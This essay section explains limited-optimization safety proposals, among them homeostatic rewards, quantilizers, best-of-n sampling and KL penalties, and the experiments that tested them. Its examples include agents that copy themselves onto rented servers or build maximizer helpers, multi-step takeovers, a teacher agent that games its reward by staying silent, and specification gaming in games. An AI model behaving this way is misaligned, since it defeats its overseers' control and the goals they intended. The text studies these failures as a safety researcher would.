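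### Whether it could still build a dangerous helper

Roland Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes goals modeled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature and other conditions within healthy limits. The agent has a target for each of several quantities, and its reward falls with the square of its distance from each one:

reward = −Σ wᵢ × (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²,

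where wᵢ is the weight of quantity i. Too much of anything is as bad as too little. Unlike Heitzig's agents, though, an agent that maximizes this reward is still a maximizer, with a reason to keep recounting its stamps.

A commenter on the post imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but finds every action slightly unpleasant. The AI wouldn't build a fortress around the bin, because that would make the paperclips only a little safer. But it could rent a server and run a copy of itself without the aversion to effort. The copy would keep working to raise the probability that the bin holds exactly 100 paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%, while the original did nothing more.

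Pihlakas agreed that something like this could happen but disputed that making the copy would have no downside for the original. An agent with several goals would have to consider how the fortress affected its other goals, and it would remain responsible for whatever its copy did. He also pointed out that an order for 100 paperclips doesn't usually mean that 100 must stay in the bin forever, since the customer may want to take them away. These are good reasons not to give a powerful agent a single goal, but having several goals helps only if they cover the harm the copy might do.

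Heitzig's agents have less reason to build this helper, because they don't need the extra certainty, but they could still build others. A helper that seizes the printing presses and delivers exactly 100 stamps keeps the total within range. Ordering 100 stamps and also building Armstrong's helper, which turns the universe into cream cheese, keeps the total within range too if the stamps arrive first. The upper limit excludes a helper only if it pushes the measured quantity too high. Heitzig's group has discussed a further rule against causing other agents to maximize, but in 2024 it put this outside the project's scope.

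### Tests on language models

All these designs assume that engineers can write the agent's decision rule. Today's most capable AI systems are trained instead, and users state their goals in words. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, could keep to a limited goal over time. They ran each simulation ten times, for 100 steps each time.

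In one simulation, each of two models had to keep a bodily measure near a target of 100 by deciding how much to eat, while random changes pushed the measure up or down. Eating could only raise the measure, so when it was above the target, the model had to eat nothing and wait. Both models mostly managed this. They did much worse with two independent measures, even though this only meant doing the same task twice at once.

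In one run, GPT-4o mini let the second measure climb to 284 above its target by step 26. From step 31 it raised the amount it ate for that measure by five units at almost every step, from 15 to 325, and finished 10,978 above the target. In another run, it kept both measures close to their targets for about 40 steps, then overate and finished with the second measure 227 too high. Models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong, according to an earlier account of the experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta's *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*.

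Another simulation let the model divide up to ten units per step between two stocks. Each unit earned a smaller reward the more of that stock the model already had, so the best strategy was to keep the stocks balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by balancing them but soon put everything into the first stock, and ended with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. An explicit hint to balance the stocks helped considerably, but not always. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an even split, put all ten units into the second stock from the sixth step on, and ended with 1,105 units of one and 125 of the other.

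Pihlakas and Kuriakose say these failures resemble those of a runaway maximizer. The behavior is similar, but the models were not maximizing the reward they were given. They were told to "optimise for the best rewards", and the reward fell when a measure went too far above its target, so a competent maximizer would have stopped eating. The paper suggests several explanations but doesn't establish which is right. One is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions, which would fit the steady increases of five. The paper also reports examples of failure without overall failure rates. Much more capable models have appeared since, so we can infer little from these results about how often current systems would fail.

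The experiments show that a trained model can understand a limited goal, keep to it for dozens of steps and then abandon it. They don't show a model considering whether to become a maximizer. They also don't test the arguments of Miles and Armstrong, which concern agents that calculate expected utilities and choose plans accordingly. SatisfIA's guarantee applies to an agent that runs its algorithm, not to a language model told to stay within a range.

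Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may be partly to blame if it simply adds up rewards for different goals. Ten units of one good then count as much as five of each of two goods, so a model loses nothing by neglecting one. If the value of each good were instead the square root of its amount, five of each would score about 4.5 and ten of one only about 3.2. In December 2025 Three Laws, a research collective to which Pihlakas belongs, published an agenda for training AI systems with functions like this, in which each additional unit is worth less. Such training might well produce more balanced behavior, but a system that learned to maximize the new function would still be a maximizer.

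## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

Thresholds and ranges restrict a plan's score. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed restricting how unusual the agent's choices may be instead. Her paper *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent that picks at random from the better actions in a distribution its designers trust. MIRI's *New paper* summarizes the paper, and Miles later made a video explaining it.

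### How a quantilizer chooses

A *quantilizer* needs a utility function, a *base distribution* and a fraction q. The base distribution gives each action a probability under some trusted way of acting, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent then follows three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one would take the total past q, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
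3. It picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution allows.

Suppose the stamp collector's base distribution is what a human assistant would do if asked for stamps. The table shows the result for q = 0.1, with no cap on utility.

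| Plan | Base probability | Expected stamps | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the printing presses | 0.000001 | 999.9 billion | 0.00001 |
| Buy an old collection at auction | 0.039999 | 400 | 0.39999 |
| Order 100 stamps from each of two sellers | 0.16 | 198 | 0.6 |
| Order 100 stamps from one seller | 0.5 | 99 | 0 |
| Buy a sheet of 20 at the post office | 0.3 | 20 | 0 |

A maximizer would seize the presses every time, while the quantilizer does so once in 100,000 runs and otherwise gets its stamps in a way a keen assistant might.

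### The guarantee

Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a. The quantilizer keeps at most γ(a) of it, then divides by q so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its probability P(a) of taking the action is therefore limited:

P(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the number of trees the action destroys. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

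Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. Miles had complained that a designer who protects 20 things leaves the 21st unprotected. A quantilizer also protects the 21st, as long as people seldom damage it.

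The same limit applies to building a maximizer. MIRI says maximizing may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. A satisficer can accept a plan to build a maximizer because it scores well. A high score can also put the plan in a quantilizer's top tenth, but the quantilizer is still at most ten times as likely as a person to choose it. If a person would build a maximizer one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000.

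This limit also applies to groups of actions. If a person has a total chance of one in a million of choosing any version of a dangerous plan, the quantilizer's total chance is at most one in 100,000. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a short forum introduction to quantilizers, worried that a superintelligence could get around the limit by generating thousands of trivial variations on one such plan. That would work if the agent wrote its own list of actions, but the base distribution supplies the list.

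Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about power-seeking doesn't generally apply either, because a quantilizer's choice depends on the base distribution as well as on expected utility. The theorem would apply if the base distribution made every possible outcome equally likely, so the designer can't use just any distribution.

Taylor also proves that a quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible if its expected cost must stay within 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function is. An agent that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution would break this limit if all the cost lay in that action, so the probability of each action a can be at most γ(a)/q. To get the most expected utility, the agent should give the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer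 does. The proof assumes that the designer knows only that the cost is never negative, so a designer who knows more might find something better.

### When the guarantee gives little protection

A quantilizer is safe only if its base distribution is. If one assistant in 20 would do something disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do it up to half the time without violating the guarantee. Even one chance in 100,000 is too high if the disaster is bad enough and the agent is widely used. A company that ran the stamp collector 100,000 times would expect it to seize the printing presses about once.

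Taylor also points out a problem when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad effects. Suppose one ordinary action in ten does 100 units of hidden harm, and another one in ten does 100 units of hidden good. The hidden effects of a person's actions then average out to zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might draw only from the harmful tenth, doing 100 units of harm on average. This is within the limit, because the base distribution's expected harm is 10 and the quantilizer may multiply that by ten. The limit applies only to harm, so it doesn't account for the loss of the good that used to offset it.

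Repeated choices are a more serious problem. Suppose a takeover requires 20 steps, and a person who reached each step would take it with probability 0.1. The chance that a person takes all 20 is 10⁻²⁰. If each step is also the best-scoring tenth of the options at the time, an agent that quantilizes every choice with q = 0.1 is certain to take all 20. Quantilizing makes each step ten times as likely, and over 20 steps those increases multiply to a factor of 10²⁰.

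Repetition does no special damage if the harms from separate choices add up, since the total is also at most ten times as large. Repetition is dangerous when the harm depends on a combination of choices. In one of Taylor's examples, a trading program decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share, with even odds in the base distribution. Another computer records the choices as zeros and ones, and after a million of them runs the record as a program. No single trade is more than twice as likely as it would be by chance, but together the trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI.

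A designer can avoid this by quantilizing once, over strategies for the whole task. Any given strategy is then at most ten times as likely as it would be from a person. Spread evenly over 20 steps, that factor makes each step only about 1.12 times as likely, so the agent can't improve on a person by much.

A simple game shows the trade-off between scoring higher and staying close to the base distribution. An agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum. Under the base distribution, both numbers are uniformly random. With q = 1/8, quantilizing each number separately gives an average score of 1.875, but can make a pair of numbers 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair together limits that increase to 8 times and lowers the average score to about 1.67.

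### Discarding the very best actions

If disasters tend to score highest, it seems odd for a quantilizer to keep the top of the ranking. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023), Alex Altair asks why it shouldn't draw from between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or just take the action at the 99th.

For the stamp collector, discarding the top 1% would rule out seizing the printing presses and weaken the guarantee only slightly. The agent would draw from 9% of the base distribution instead of 10%, so a remaining action could become about 11 times as likely instead of 10 times.

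The proposal to discard the top actions lacks a proof because Taylor's guarantee has to hold for every possible cost function, including one under which only actions between the 90th and 99th percentiles are harmful. In that case, discarding the top makes harm more likely. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is riskier still. If that action has a base probability of one in a million and is harmful, the agent has made it a million times as likely.

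According to one reply to Altair, cutting off the top can be the best policy if the utility function becomes less accurate quickly enough as scores rise. A designer who knew exactly how the errors were distributed could calculate the best percentile and always choose it, but small mistakes about the rarest and largest errors could change the answer. Cutting off the top seems sensible for the stamp collector, since it is hard to get a trillion stamps harmlessly. But it relies on the belief that disasters are concentrated among the highest-scoring actions, and Taylor's guarantee doesn't need that belief.

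Another reply accepts the idea for an AI that stacks blocks but not for one that cures cancer. People hardly ever cure cancer, so an agent can't do it while staying within what a person is likely to do. A series of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is also not a strategy at the 99th percentile.

### Carey's experiments

Ryan Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple games. *Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated goal in a way the designer didn't want. In each game, Carey gave the agents a flawed reward and a set of human demonstrations.

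| Game | Demonstrations | Reward given to the agent | What the maximizer learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stay on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Lean forward and fall over instead of hopping along |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's score | Trap the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce |

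To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the flawed reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction. He compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an agent trained to maximize the reward.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on the true measure in all three games. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than the imitator, while those with larger fractions were only slightly better. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing much more strongly than they support it over copying people.

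The results also didn't follow the theory closely. Carey treats the true reward as the stated reward plus a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part costs the demonstrators at most k on average. If the hidden part can only be negative, a quantilizer's true reward is on average at least

(average stated reward of the top fraction q) − k/q.

Only Video Pinball meets this condition, yet quantilizing helped most in Hopper. One difficulty is that the networks only approximated a quantilizer and had few demonstrations to learn from. The top 1% contained about 38 demonstrations in Hopper and four in Video Pinball.

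The formula still helps in deciding when to quantilize. If k = 1, imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average stated reward minus 1, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees the average of the top tenth minus 10. The quantilizer has the better guarantee only if the top tenth's average exceeds the overall average by more than 9.

Carey also proves that the advantage disappears under other assumptions. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but the harm has a known limit, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximization, depending on the numbers.

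### Choosing the best of several answers

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But language models make it fairly easy to approximate one, because they learn to predict human writing and so can supply a base distribution.

Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests asking a model to describe how a good person would carry out a task, sampling many answers and returning the best. This method, called *best-of-n sampling*, gives the same kind of protection as a quantilizer. An answer with base probability p can be returned only if it is among the n samples, which has a probability of at most n × p. With ten samples, a one-in-a-million answer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of being returned, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Under that limit, the quantilizer's choice is slightly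 better on average, at the 95th percentile compared with about the 91st for the best of ten.

Jermyn doubts that this helps much. A thousand samples provide only about ten bits of optimization, since 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Taking more samples also makes it more likely that one of them has an untrustworthy source, such as the model imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a brilliant biologist. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than systems that don't start from human behavior, not to make such models safer. That is a fair defense of Taylor's proposal, but it means that a quantilizer's safety depends mostly on the base distribution.

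The prompt can remove the protection before sampling starts. Carey has noted that models like GPT-3 resemble quantilizers with a very low q, equal to the probability that a person would have written the prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, an answer can be a billion times as likely after the prompt as it was in human writing generally. A prompt that asks for something no person has done therefore leaves almost no guarantee of safety.

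### Penalties for straying from a trusted model

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which for a new distribution P and a base distribution Q is

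KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 never makes anything more than ten times as likely, so its divergence is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms).

A penalty doesn't set a fixed ceiling for each action as a quantilizer does. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives what ideal training with the penalty would produce. If R(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the strength of the penalty, the new probability of y is proportional to

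Q(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Suppose β = 1, all ordinary answers earn the same reward, and a disastrous answer has a base probability of one in a million. If the disastrous answer earns 10 more than the others, its probability rises to about 2%. If it earns 20 more, it becomes almost certain. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would keep the disastrous answer's probability at one in 100,000 in both cases.

Developers often adjust β to hold the divergence near a target, but that doesn't restore the ceiling. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, so that enormous errors are too common to ignore. Suppose a worthless answer with a base probability of one in a billion mistakenly earns a reward of a million. A model that gives this answer one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1,000, with a divergence of only about 0.013 nats.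 The quantilizer gives it at most one time in 100 million, even though its divergence may be far larger.

### When the trusted distribution is a prediction

Both methods usually start from a model's prediction of what people would do, since nobody can write down the real distribution. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the difference between the prediction and what people would actually do matters most in new situations. A careful predictor that has never seen people in a situation can't be sure what they would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. A trained agent can then seek out those actions.

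Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computer program and favors short ones. One program might predict that people act normally until some unprecedented event, and then maximize reward. Until the event happens, this program fits the evidence as well as one that predicts normal behavior throughout. The predictor therefore still gives it some weight, reduced only because it is slightly longer. An agent under a KL limit can wait for the event, use up part of that limit once to switch to that behavior, and maximize from then on. More data about people barely helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

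A KL limit of 20 nats allows an agent to adopt, with certainty, a behavior that the base model would show about once in 485 million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied once to the whole strategy, would adopt it at most about once in 48 million times. The quantilizer loses this advantage if it quantilizes each step separately.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student, and rewarded it when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Mixtral without this training served as the base model. They had tried an ordinary penalty, but it stopped constraining the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, so they set a strict budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

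With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half the maximum reward, so the agent could collect many such rewards quickly by staying silent. The agent used much of its budget early on. After that, staying silent used almost none, because a model predicts more silence when the conversation so far has been silent. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

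A limit of 10 nats allows behavior that the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who wrote "I didn't want to bother you." The agent was therefore close to Mixtral but probably much further from the people Mixtral had learned to imitate. The experiment shows that an agent can stay within a fairly tight limit and still behave very differently from a person. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event or seizing control of its reward, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models.

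They propose a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible models of what a person would do and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives 0.7 and 0.3, the imitator uses 0.6 and 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.1, it asks a person for help. As long as the true model is among those it considers, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action.

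The same imitator would also let a quantilizer's guarantee apply relative to the person instead of an imperfect copy, if asking for help counted as one of the actions. No harmful action could then be more than 1/q times as likely as it would be for the person. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time, but they could not test the imitator because they had no practical way to build it.
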